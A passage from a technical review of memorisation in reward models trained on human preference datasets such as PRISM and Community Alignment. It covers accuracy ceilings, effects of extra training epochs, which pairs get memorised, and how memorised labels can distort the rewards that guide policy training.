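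Suppose c is 73%, as for the comparisons in the three-option example, and a reward model reaches 90% accuracy on its training pairs. The best possible rule gets 27% of the labels wrong and the model gets only 10% wrong, so at least 17% of the labels are ones that the model fits and the best rule doesn't. In a dataset the size of PRISM, that is about 9,800 pairs. Chance can't explain this gap, because the standard error of the accuracy on 57,900 independent labels is only about 0.2 percentage points. PRISM's labels aren't fully independent, which makes the error larger, but nowhere near 17 points.

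The test also works for the loss. If people split 73 to 27 on every pair, a rule fixed in advance has an expected loss of at least about 0.58, so a training loss well below that is a sign of memorisation.

The test requires an estimate of c. If two people agree at rate A, then c lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. The two datasets imagined earlier both have an agreement rate of 72%, and they mark the ends of this range. The value of c is 72% in the dataset that mixes unanimous and evenly split pairs, and 83% in the one where every pair divides people 83 to 17.

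For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. This puts the ceiling between 63% and 76%, although the formula assumes that both people come from the same group. After one epoch, their ten models together ranked about 75% of the training pairs as labelled. That is just inside the range, so the ceiling test can't show whether those models had memorised anything.

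A reward model can memorise labels and still have an accuracy well below the ceiling. If its general rules get 60% of labels right and it memorises a quarter of the rest, it would still reach only 70%. The ceiling also depends on how much information the model has about the person. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and someone who mentions their church has given a clue about which reply they will prefer. A rule that uses such clues can predict labels better than the general level of agreement would suggest, without memorising them. Verhoeven and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing models trained with and without each pair.

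The unpredictability of text similarly sets a minimum loss for a base language model on new text, so a training loss below that minimum would reveal memorisation. But nobody knows how unpredictable web text is, because researchers can't ask an author to write the next word again. In preference data, they can measure the disagreement by asking more people about the same pair.

### What happens over several epochs

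During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so the training loss is a fair measure of how well the model predicts unseen labels. This is no longer true in the second epoch, when the pairs repeat. The loss should drop as soon as the second epoch begins if the model has retained information about individual pairs, and continue smoothly if it hasn't.

Verhoeven and colleagues saw a sharp drop in loss after every epoch, and the curves looked similar in all 25 runs, though each used a different subset of the data. They kept the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate did not cause the drops. The drops are therefore good evidence that the models retained information about particular pairs for an entire epoch.

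The models performed best on validation data after the first epoch, but the researchers trained them for three to study memorisation in models trained for longer than they needed. By the end of the third epoch, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over guessing on each dataset. They kept most of what they had learned about people's preferences in general, even as they memorised labels.

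Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models built on Llama 2 7B. In the first epoch, performance on the training and validation sets rose almost together. After that, training performance kept rising, while performance on unseen pairs stalled and then fell slightly. In a separate comparison of training methods, the standard method did best on the original validation set at around 4,500 steps, just before the first epoch ended at roughly 4,800 steps (about 153,000 training pairs in batches of 32).

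They also tracked how confident the model was. By about 10,000 steps, or two epochs, most of the predicted probabilities on both the training and validation sets were close to 0 or 1, as expected if the gaps kept growing. Such confidence about unseen pairs can't be right when people agree only 63% of the time. It also increases the loss from wrong predictions, which is 1.17 for a gap of −0.8 but 4.02 for a gap of −4. The loss on new pairs can therefore rise steeply while accuracy hardly changes.

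#### Score inflation

Wang and colleagues report that reward scores also jumped noticeably at around 5,000 and 10,000 steps, close to the ends of the first and second epochs. The difference between the scores of chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same, even though the training loss was falling. They call this reward inflation.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the overall level of the scores can inflate without memorisation. But the jumps came roughly when the model started to see the same pairs again, which suggests a connection. A falling training loss also means that the gaps on the training pairs must have changed. The steady difference that Wang and colleagues observed was therefore probably measured on unseen pairs, or was an average in which some gaps grew while others shrank.

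Verhoeven and colleagues added a centring term to their loss to discourage scores from drifting away from zero, but their models still memorised labels. Such a term usually penalises the sum of the two scores in a pair, so it can keep the scores from inflating without limiting the gap between them.

### Why the results of extra epochs differ

Cohere describes this problem in *Command A* (2025), its technical report on the language model of the same name. It found that reward models tended to memorise heavily and that their performance suffered a "catastrophic collapse" in a second epoch over the same data, though the report gives no figures for this. Cohere therefore split training into two stages with different data, first one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then training on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

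At the other extreme, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, also describes training new ones for one, two and three epochs. It concluded that more than one epoch can be beneficial, contrary to accepted practice. The studies by Wang, Zhu and Verhoeven fall between these extremes and show a modest decline.

#### Different measures of success

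Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Verhoeven and colleagues counted how often the model agreed with people's choices. Malik and colleagues mostly tested whether a reward model could pick the one correct response out of four. They avoided pairs labelled by human preference because such labels are subjective, and their 1,865 prompts cover areas such as mathematics, factual accuracy and following precise instructions. A second epoch could make a model better at spotting factual errors but worse at predicting which response a new person will prefer, so both findings could be correct.

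It also matters whether a study reports loss or accuracy. The one-epoch rule goes back to a 2022 OpenAI paper, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, observed that test loss could rise after one epoch. Overconfidence alone can cause such a rise, and a benchmark that only checks which response scores highest would not detect that overconfidence.

#### The labels

Extra epochs should do less harm when the labels are more reliable. If everybody agrees on every pair, the accuracy ceiling is 100% and no label is an exception. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They ranked the training pairs by average gap across the ten reward models, then trained new models on increasingly large portions of the dataset, starting with the pairs with the largest gaps. As long as they left out the pairs with negative gaps, which they considered mislabelled, validation accuracy did not fall with further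 training.

This suggests that the usual decline comes largely from fitting labels that go against the general pattern. Those labels may not have been mistakes, because the researchers identified them by their disagreement with the reward models, which would also pick out labels from people with unusual but sincere preferences.

Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the Reddit summaries with the same settings. Test accuracy dropped far less than it had on HH-RLHF, so the same networks and training method can overfit one dataset badly and another only slightly. Human disagreement can't explain the difference, because a reward model produced the labels in both experiments. It must come from the texts, or from how decisively the labelling model preferred one response to the other.

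#### The amount of data

On a small dataset, a model might not finish learning the general rules in one epoch, so a second could help. On 4 million samples, the first epoch may teach it nearly everything that generalises, leaving little for a second to add except individual labels. This would fit Cohere's experience. But a small dataset doesn't guarantee that a second epoch will help. Verhoeven and colleagues had only 57,900 and 137,000 pairs, and their models were already at their best after one epoch.

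The number of pairs also may not show how often a text repeats within an epoch. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the best of four replies wins three pairs, so a model can train on the same text three times, with the same outcome, in the first epoch. In studies with only one pair per prompt and different responses in each pair, a model would reach this much repetition only in the third epoch.

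#### The learning rate

How far a gap moves depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, so two epochs at half the learning rate may change the model about as much as one epoch at the full rate. Learning rates vary widely across these studies. Wang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶, and Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁵. In the recipe that Cohere adopted, the rate peaks at 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the first stage and at 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the second.

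A high learning rate is a plausible cause of the collapse, but there is no direct evidence for it. If the collapsed runs used a rate close to Cohere's first-stage rate, each update could have changed the weights several times as much as an update in the study by Wang and colleagues. But Cohere doesn't report the settings of those runs, and the effect of a learning rate also depends on the optimiser, the batch size and the network.

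#### The size of the model and how much of it is trained

Larger networks can memorise more labels, but they also start with better general knowledge, which should leave them fewer to memorise. The evidence doesn't show a strong effect in either direction. Models of all three sizes that Zhu and colleagues tested began to overfit within two epochs. When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their PRISM experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, it memorised slightly more, and its performance on unseen pairs was hardly better. Neither study included a model close in size to the largest reward model that Malik and colleagues trained, which has 70 billion parameters.

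The choice between an adapter and full training may matter more. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which adapters memorised less of the training data than full training did, in some cases even when both performed equally well on new text. They trained only about 2% of their model's parameters. If adapters also memorise less in reward models, training the whole network on PRISM for three epochs should produce more memorisation than they measured, and perhaps a larger fall in accuracy than two points.

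## Which preference pairs reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues calculated CM for every preference pair in PRISM and in their subset of Community Alignment, then looked for what the most memorised pairs had in common. They report three patterns. The reward models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. They also picked up incidental features of how each dataset was made, such as which chat model had written a reply. Finally, they favoured longer and more compliant answers on unseen pairs, but memorised exceptions to this preference. The evidence for this last pattern is fairly good, at least in PRISM. The finding about strong preferences is harder to interpret, because several features of the experiment could have produced it.

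### How they searched for patterns

Each training run began with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to teach the model the chat format. Each user was left out of five of the 25 runs. If two like-minded users were always left out together, the models could never learn one user's tastes from the other's data, and TG would be too low for both. The researchers therefore searched for an arrangement in which any two users shared at most three of their five absences.

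They then described each response with 84 features, covering its length and complexity, emotional tone, politeness, how human it sounded, what it was doing (such as apologising or giving an opinion), whether it complied with the request, and whether it was sycophantic. They annotated these features using standard language tools and other AI models. For each pair, they took the difference in each feature between the chosen and rejected responses. They also included the user information recorded in the datasets, the user margin and, for PRISM, the model that wrote each response.

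A small neural network was trained to predict TM, TG and CM from these features. On held-out pairs, it explained 56% of the variation in TM, 52% in TG and 39% in CM for PRISM, and 63%, about 38% and about 33% for Community Alignment. The fit is poorer for CM partly because each TG value is an average over only five models, so it contains noise that no feature can predict. Features that affect TM and TG equally also cancel out of CM.

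The researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the network's predictions. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For example, if the network predicts an unusually high CM for a pair whose chosen reply is one word long, SHAP might attribute most of the difference to the reply's length and a little to its tone. The table gives the average size of these contributions, ignoring their direction, for groups of related features.

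| Group of features | PRISM: TM | TG | CM | Community Alignment: TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each reply | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
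| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The units are probably standard deviations, because an average contribution of 0.83 is too large for a quantity between 0 and 1. If so, TM, TG and CM each have their own scale, so a group's TG figure can't be subtracted from its TM figure to get its effect on CM, and comparisons between those columns are only approximate.

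The contributions are also associations. If one company's model tends to write long replies, the regression may not correctly separate the contribution of length from that of the model's identity. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to intervene inside the reward models to establish causes.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters to check whether the results depended on model size, using eight training runs with each pair and two without it. The values for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same groups of features were most important for CM. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

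### The memorisation map

On the map of TM (horizontal) against TG (vertical), most pairs lie below the diagonal, so training on a pair usually made the models assign a higher probability to the person's choice. The densest cluster is in the top right corner, where the models predict the choice well whether or not they were trained on the pair. Pairs with a high CM, towards the bottom right, are rare. A few pairs have a negative CM, as if training on them had made the models worse at predicting them. These also tend to lie near the top right corner, and the researchers attribute the negative values to noise.

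A pair can only have a high CM if its TG is low, so the bottom right of the map contains pairs that the models' general rules get wrong but that the models memorise during training. If the general rules get a pair wrong and the models can't fit it in training either, it appears at the bottom left.

The 84 features reflect the researchers' guesses about what might matter. To look for others, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a list of features and reconstruct the input from that list. Only a few features can be active at once, which encourages each to stand for one recognisable thing. The input was the difference between the language model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The autoencoder had 32 features, with about four active for any pair, and was also trained to predict which of four regions of the map the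 pair came from. GPT-5 then described each feature from example pairs.

In PRISM, replies in the top right were typically long and neutral, and complied fully with the request. In the high-CM region, the chosen replies were brief, sometimes a single word. The feature described as "gives brief, non-elaborated responses" had a weight of +0.50 for the high-CM region and −0.46 for the top right. In the middle of the map, where TM and TG are both moderate, the autoencoder identified politically charged topics on which the preferred reply depends on the user's views.

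These descriptions are rough. The researchers validated each one by having another AI model judge how well it applied to 300 pairs, then correlating those judgments with the feature's activity. For PRISM, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.79. The feature for brief responses scored 0.41, and the feature most strongly associated with the middle region, about the factual background to conflicts, scored 0.22. The autoencoder found much less in Community Alignment. Formatting came up in every region, probably because one model wrote all the replies and they differ in subtler ways.

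### Strong preferences

In PRISM, TM rose steadily with the user margin, while TG hardly changed except at the extremes. For example, if one person rated two replies 95 and 10, and another rated two replies 60 and 55, models trained on both pairs would separate the replies in the first pair more confidently than those in the second. Models trained on neither pair would show little difference in confidence between the two.

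Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the reward models memorise easy pairs, which they already rank correctly, because widening the score gap on such pairs is a safe way to lower the loss. They call this misallocated memorisation and think an ideal model would memorise the difficult pairs instead.

#### Were these pairs easy?

A comparison that is easy for a person can still be hard for a reward model. If TG barely depends on the user margin, models that weren't trained on a pair in which the user strongly preferred one response do no better on it than on other pairs, so they can't already have been ranking it correctly.

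One figure in the paper's tables points the other way. On its own, the user margin explains 30% of the variation in TG for PRISM, nearly as much as the 36% it explains for TM. Strongly preferred pairs might then be easier for the models after all, but the difference between TM and TG that counts as memorisation would also be smaller. The figures for single groups may not be reliable, though, because length and complexity have no explanatory power in them, even though that group has the second-largest effect on TG.

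The high-CM region also counts against the idea that the models mostly memorise easy pairs, because it consists of pairs that models get wrong without training on them, such as those where someone preferred a one-word reply. The middle region fits the researchers' account better, since the models neither predicted nor memorised choices on divisive topics especially well. Conversations that PRISM participants started about controversial subjects likewise had slightly lower CM than unguided ones.

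Even if reward models do memorise strong preferences more than weak ones, it isn't obvious that the reverse would be better. In the small repeat test described earlier, people stuck to their strong preferences more often than to their weak ones, so a memorised strong preference is more likely to be one the person still holds.

#### Why the loss alone doesn't explain it

The adapter had capacity to spare, so easy pairs weren't using up capacity that hard pairs needed, although the word "misallocated" suggests they were. Training time is more limited, but under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss most of it goes to hard pairs, because the loss produces the largest updates where the model ranks a pair wrongly. Something else must have favoured the strongly preferred pairs, and there are two obvious candidates in PRISM.

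The user-margin term in the PRISM loss can make CM count a strong preference as more memorised than a weak one, even when the model fits both equally well by that loss. Suppose training continues until a weak preference with a margin of 0 and a strong one with a margin of 1 have the same loss. If the reward gap on the weak pair is 2, the gap on the strong pair must be 3, which gives TM values of 0.88 and 0.95. If models trained without these pairs give each a gap of 0.8, or a TG of 0.69, then CM is 0.19 for the weak preference and 0.26 for the strong one.

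The other possible explanation is how PRISM turns rankings into pairs. Suppose a person ranks four replies and the reward model scores each one a point above the next. Neighbouring replies differ by 1 point, which gives a TM of 0.73. The best and worst replies differ by 3, which gives 0.95, and their user ratings also differ most. TM therefore rises with the user margin even if the model has learned every step of the ranking equally well. TG would rise less, because the model often gets the order of unseen replies wrong, and a wide gap in the wrong direction lowers the probability of the person's choice. At least two-thirds of PRISM's pairs come from first turns, which usually have four replies.

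If the training code used the sign printed in the paper, the margin term would have worked against the pattern instead of helping to cause it. Retraining the PRISM models without the term would show how much it contributed, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't report such a run.

#### Community Alignment

Neither explanation applies to Community Alignment, because its loss had no margin term and its users picked one winner out of four without ranking the losers. The user margin was still the strongest predictor of both TM and CM there. This supports the researchers' view, but less than it first appears to, because the margin measures something different there.

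Since the users gave no ratings, the researchers estimated margins from prompts that several people had answered. They used the difference between the shares of people who chose each of the two replies, and how evenly choices were spread across all four replies. A large margin therefore means that people agreed, not that any of them felt strongly. Where people disagreed, no model can fit all of their labels, so TM has to be lower on average, regardless of how the model memorises.

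The way the data is arranged may also partly explain the effect on CM. When the researchers held out one user, most of the others who had judged the same replies stayed in the training data. Removing one label out of ten or more should change the scores very little, so CM should be low for any shared prompt, whether or not people agreed. High values should come mainly from prompts that only one person answered. The paper doesn't specify what margin it assigns to these prompts. If it counts a single person's choice as unanimous, some of the association between margin and CM is due only to the difference between shared and unshared prompts.

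### Which model wrote the reply

Model identity had the largest average effect on CM in PRISM. The reward models' input didn't include the names of the 21 chat models, so the reward models must have distinguished them by style. They scored some chat models consistently higher than others, and the resulting ranking closely matched the ranking from users' ratings. Kendall's tau for the two rankings was 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

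When a favoured chat model's reply lost to one from a less favoured model, reward models that hadn't seen the pair did much worse than usual, while those trained on it did only moderately worse. The reward models had learned a general rule about which chat models people like and had memorised exceptions to it. TM was substantially lower when both replies came from the same chat model, as in all later turns. The rule can't rank such replies, and two replies in the same style may also be harder to tell apart.

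Verhoeven and colleagues seem to go too far in treating model identity as a shortcut that reveals little about human preference in general. Better chat models write better replies on average, so part of what the reward models learned from a model's style may be a fair estimate of quality. Relying on style becomes a shortcut when a weaker model gives the better answer, or when someone uses the reward model to score a chat model that wasn't among the 21. In the pair about grief, the reply beginning "Remember that healing takes time" might score higher because it sounds like a popular model, and a kinder reply from a clumsy model would lose to it.

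### Education and recruitment wave

In Community Alignment, facts about the user had the second-largest effect on CM. Most of that effect came from people with no education beyond secondary school, who made up 14% of users and supplied about 22% of the pairs. Their choices were harder to predict than other people's even when the model had trained on them, and the difference was larger when it had not. On the scale of the table, belonging to this group lowered TM by 0.59 and TG by 0.82, and raised CM by 0.34.

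The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the subjects they discussed. The users did differ in how they had joined, with about nine in ten coming from a second wave of recruitment that Zhang and colleagues ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait by inferring it from people's prompts and preferences.

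The way they split the data suggests otherwise. They held out individual users, so when one member of the second wave was held out, most of the others were still in the training data. If the models had learned to recognise the group and its preferences, they would have predicted the missing member's choices better, and TG would have been higher. The low TG suggests that the models memorised what individuals had chosen and learned little about the group that carried over from one member to another.

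These choices may have been so hard to predict because the users had more varied tastes or labelled less carefully, or because the second wave used a slightly different procedure. The second wave consisted almost entirely of less educated users and included nearly all of them, so the data can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment.

### Longer and more compliant answers

Together, the length and complexity features affected TG more than TM in both datasets. In PRISM, reward models predicted a person's choice better when the chosen reply was longer or more complex, and this mattered most for pairs they hadn't seen. Training on a pair made a large difference when the person had chosen the shorter reply. Of these features, the number of distinct words had the strongest effect. The researchers conclude that the models over-apply a rule that longer is better, and memorise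 the pairs that violate it. The autoencoder results support this, since high-CM pairs have brief chosen replies.

The definition of CM explains part of the pattern, because pairs that break a general rule have a low TG, which leaves room for a high CM. If the models had failed to learn these exceptions, the pairs would have stayed at the bottom left of the map. Many moved to the right, which shows that the models fitted those labels while keeping the rule that contradicted them.

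In an older study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same rule by a different method. They trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human judgments about long answers to questions. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. They then balanced the data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, and the new model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding some of it, which may account for part of the fall. Even so, much of the original model's accuracy must have come from length.

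Length had no such consistent effect in Community Alignment, possibly because a single model wrote all four replies. Unseen choices were easier to predict when the chosen reply had more tokens and harder when it had more sentences, but both trends were close to zero. In PRISM, longer replies may also have come from better models, which would make length a more useful clue.

Compliance followed a similar pattern to length in PRISM. The table shows how much TM, TG and CM changed when the chosen reply had a feature that the rejected one lacked, on the same scale as the earlier table.

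| Feature of the chosen reply | Share of pairs that differ in it | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies partially | 23% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
| Complies fully | 35% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Refuses | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Comments on itself or the conversation | 12% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 15% | −0.07 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
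| Validates the user | 8% | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The models did well on unseen pairs when people chose a compliant reply, so predicting those preferences required little memorisation. Outright refusals had almost no effect on CM, although Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that refusals must be memorised. Models were somewhat worse at predicting a preference for a refusal, whether or not they had trained on the pair. The evidence for memorisation comes mainly from features that often accompany a refusal, such as disclaimers and remarks like "as an AI". Community Alignment can't be used to test this, because only about 0.01% of its pairs contain one reply that refuses and one that doesn't.

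The two results for sycophancy differ in direction. Reward models predicted that people would prefer replies that validated the user, which fits the usual worry about flattering chatbots. But they were worse at predicting unseen choices when the chosen reply accepted the user's framing without question, so if anything they predicted a preference for the reply that didn't. Both effects were small on average because few pairs differ in these ways.

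Replies in a language other than English give the clearest example of a memorised exception. In only about 1% of PRISM's pairs is one reply in English and the other not. Models that hadn't trained on such a pair were noticeably worse at predicting that someone would choose the non-English reply, while models that had trained on it did about as well as on any other pair. A person who writes in Spanish may well want an answer in Spanish, but the models evidently stored many of these choices without learning when people prefer a non-English reply.

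### Other studies of individual pairs

Several other studies have examined individual preference pairs, though they measure what a pair does for the rest of the dataset instead of how far the model has memorised it. Most use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a set of validation pairs would change if one training pair counted for slightly more. They need only one trained model, whereas CM needs many. The influence of training pair i is

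influence(i) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the training pair's loss, ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the final weights. If the result is positive, giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss. If the validation set contained only the training pair, the formula would estimate something close to CM, namely how much the pair helps the model predict that pair's label.

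Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and changed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer reply. They trained a reward model on this data for four epochs and measured each pair's influence on a validation set in which the preferred replies were helpful and short. They scored the method by the probability that it ranked a random altered pair above a random unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.80 for length and, in a similar experiment, 0.711 for labels altered to favour sycophantic replies.

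Other measures, including the reward model's confidence in each label, scored around 0.6. Memorisation would help explain why confidence worked so poorly, because after four epochs a model may have fitted the altered labels almost as closely as the genuine ones.

They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This agrees with the finding that individual labels can make a reward model favour length. But it doesn't show that the model had memorised those labels, and the reviewers may simply have disagreed with some of the original annotators. The results also depend on the validation set, since the score for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when Min and colleagues used validation pairs from a different dataset.

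Influence functions also tend to underestimate the effect of pairs that a model has already memorised. For the Bradley-Terry loss, ∇ℓ_i is proportional to σ(−gap), which also scales the pair's training updates. A pair the model has fitted with a gap of 4 has a multiplier of 0.018, while a pair it still misranks, with a gap of −2, has a multiplier of 0.88. All else being equal, the formula gives the memorised pair about one forty-ninth of the influence, even if that pair greatly changed the model earlier in training. A pair with a high CM could therefore have an estimated influence close to zero.

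*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses the same approach to decide which of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries to remove. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that the usual influence measures overrate some pairs and proposes a truncated version to correct this.

Dataset maps, which resemble the memorisation map but have different axes, offer another way to sort preference pairs. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted the average quality of the replies to each prompt against how much their quality varied. They then trained chat models on different thirds of the data, without a separate reward model. If easy comparisons teach a model little, the third whose replies varied most in quality should be the least useful.

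Training on the clear-cut third of pairs often produced worse chat models. With one network and training method, models trained on that third won 8.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. The win rate was 13.5% for a random third and 17.7% for the third with similar, high-quality replies. But with another network and method, the clear-cut third beat the random one on two of three benchmarks. GPT-4 supplied the labels in those experiments. On a dataset with human labels, the method that produced the 8.6% result gave win rates between 4.3% and 5.0% for every subset, so the choice of pairs made hardly any difference.

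These results give some support to Verhoeven and colleagues' view that obvious comparisons are a poor use of training. There is less evidence for their view that a reward model should memorise the difficult ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that overly difficult preference pairs made chat models significantly worse, across four models and two datasets. Wang and colleagues avoided the usual decline in accuracy by leaving out the pairs they considered mislabelled. Some pairs are difficult because the better reply differs only subtly from the other, and others because the label is wrong or reflects an unusual taste. Neither TG nor any other measure of difficulty based on a model's predictions can distinguish these cases.

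## How memorised labels change the reward that guides the policy

It isn't obvious why a memorised label for an old preference pair should affect the policy, which learns from scores for responses that it writes itself. Some of the old prompts may be reused. Malik and colleagues, for example, trained policies on prompts from a preference dataset that had also supplied training pairs for some of their reward models. But the policy's responses to those prompts are still new, and the label only records a choice between two old responses.

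Memorising a label changes the reward model's weights, and the same weights score everything the policy writes. New responses that resemble the response labelled as better may therefore score higher. A crude rule, such as a preference for long answers, may survive because the model has memorised the exceptions one by one. The gaps between scores may also become too wide, so that the policy changes too much.

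A base language model rarely outputs a memorised passage unless a prompt leads into it. But policy training searches for high-scoring responses, so it can find a false reward even if very few responses would receive it.

### False rewards that spread to new responses

Suppose a reward model simply adds up weighted features of a response. If φ(y) is the list of features of response y, and η is the learning rate, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of any response y by

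Δr(y) = η · σ(−gap) · φ(y) · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

In the earlier hymn example, the bracket contains the hymn feature, so the reward rises slightly for other replies that name hymns. It falls slightly for replies that resemble the rejected one, and doesn't change for replies that share nothing with either. For a neural network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with gradients in place of features.

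Memorised labels will hardly change the average new response's score, but training favours the responses that score highest. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's replies names a hymn, and the reward model wrongly scores these above all others. If developers draw 100 replies and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), about 10% of the kept replies will name a hymn, instead of 0.1%. A test on ordinary pairs would probably miss the error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns for this reason that accuracy on benchmark pairs can be misleading when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from those pairs.

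### Shortcuts that survive their exceptions

In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised many of the pairs in which a short reply had won, but still scored longer replies higher in pairs they weren't trained on. They argue that a policy could exploit this default, though they didn't train one to test this.

Memorising exceptions could even strengthen the rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer reply won 65 of 100 training pairs, and the reward model can learn only a fixed bonus for the longer reply. In training, the 65 ordinary pairs raise the bonus and the 35 exceptions lower it. The two effects balance when the bonus is ln(65/35), or 0.62. The model then correctly predicts that the longer reply wins 65% of the time.

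Suppose the model also learns a separate correction for each pair, much more slowly than it learns the bonus. The push is 0.65 on each exception and 0.35 on each ordinary pair, so the corrections grow faster for the exceptions. By the time they reach 3 points for the exceptions, they are only about 1.6 points for the ordinary pairs. If the bonus were still 0.62, the total push from the exceptions would now be less than half the total from the ordinary pairs. The bonus therefore rises until the two totals balance again, at about 1.03. The model now predicts that the longer of two new replies will win 74% of the time, although people's preferences haven't changed.

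Memorising the exceptions may do greater harm by keeping the model from learning when people want a short reply, for instance when they have asked for a single word. The exceptions contain whatever evidence the dataset has about this, but once the model has stored each one separately, training puts little pressure on it to learn the more useful rule.

### From scores to a policy

Policy training balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the starting policy. Zhu and colleagues give the policy that training would reach if it ran to its optimum:

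π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(λ · r̂(a))

Here π₀(a) is the starting policy's probability of response a, and r̂(a) is the reward model's score for it. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty described at the start, so a small λ means a strong penalty.

The three options from the earlier example have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the single comparison between options 1 and 3 wrongly favoured option 3, and training stopped when option 3 had a score of 6, with the other two scored correctly. The policy starts by choosing each option equally often. At λ = 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 2.7, 1 and 403, so the policy ends up choosing option 3 about 99% of the time. Only option 1 has any true reward, so the average true reward equals the probability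 of choosing it, about 0.007. With correct scores, it would be 0.58.

| λ | Correct scores, equal start | Option 3 scored 6, equal start | Option 3 scored 6, but starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.79 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

A strong penalty limits the damage without removing it. At λ = 0.2, the true reward is 0.22, much better than 0.007 but worse than the 0.33 the policy had before training. The penalty also restricts real improvement, because it applies equally whether a higher score is correct or false. With correct scores, the true reward reaches only 0.38 at λ = 0.2.

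The penalty is more useful when the starting policy rarely produces the wrongly scored response. In the last column, option 3 starts at 0.1% and the other two options share the rest equally. True reward rises at first, because the policy shifts from option 2 to option 1. It later falls, because training also multiplies the odds of option 3 against option 1 by exp(5λ), and option 3 becomes more likely than option 1 at a λ of about 1.24. This is the usual pattern of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps increasing while true quality declines.

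Developers often use much weaker penalties than those in the table. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes λ 20. At the optimum, a one-point lead in reward would multiply the odds of a class of responses by about 485 million. Training stops long before the policy reaches that optimum, so the number of training steps probably limits how far the policy moves more than the penalty does.

### Inflated score gaps

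Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling λ. In the example, this raises true reward if the scores are right, but if one is wrong, the policy reaches the harmful range at a smaller λ. Suppose a developer has chosen λ = 0.8, the best value shown in the last column. If extra epochs then double all the scores, the policy behaves as though λ were 1.6, and true reward drops from 0.64 to about 0.14.

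Developers can undo uniform inflation of the scores by rescaling them or strengthening the penalty. Uneven inflation is harder to correct, because rescaling shrinks false score advantages and real ones by the same factor.

It is uncertain how much of the inflation carries over to new responses. In the HH-RLHF experiments described earlier, reward models also became overconfident about unseen pairs, which would affect a policy. But in PRISM, the extra confidence on strongly preferred pairs appeared mainly when the models had trained on those pairs. If that confidence is limited to training pairs, it will have little effect on the policy's responses.

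### Testing the link with wrong labels

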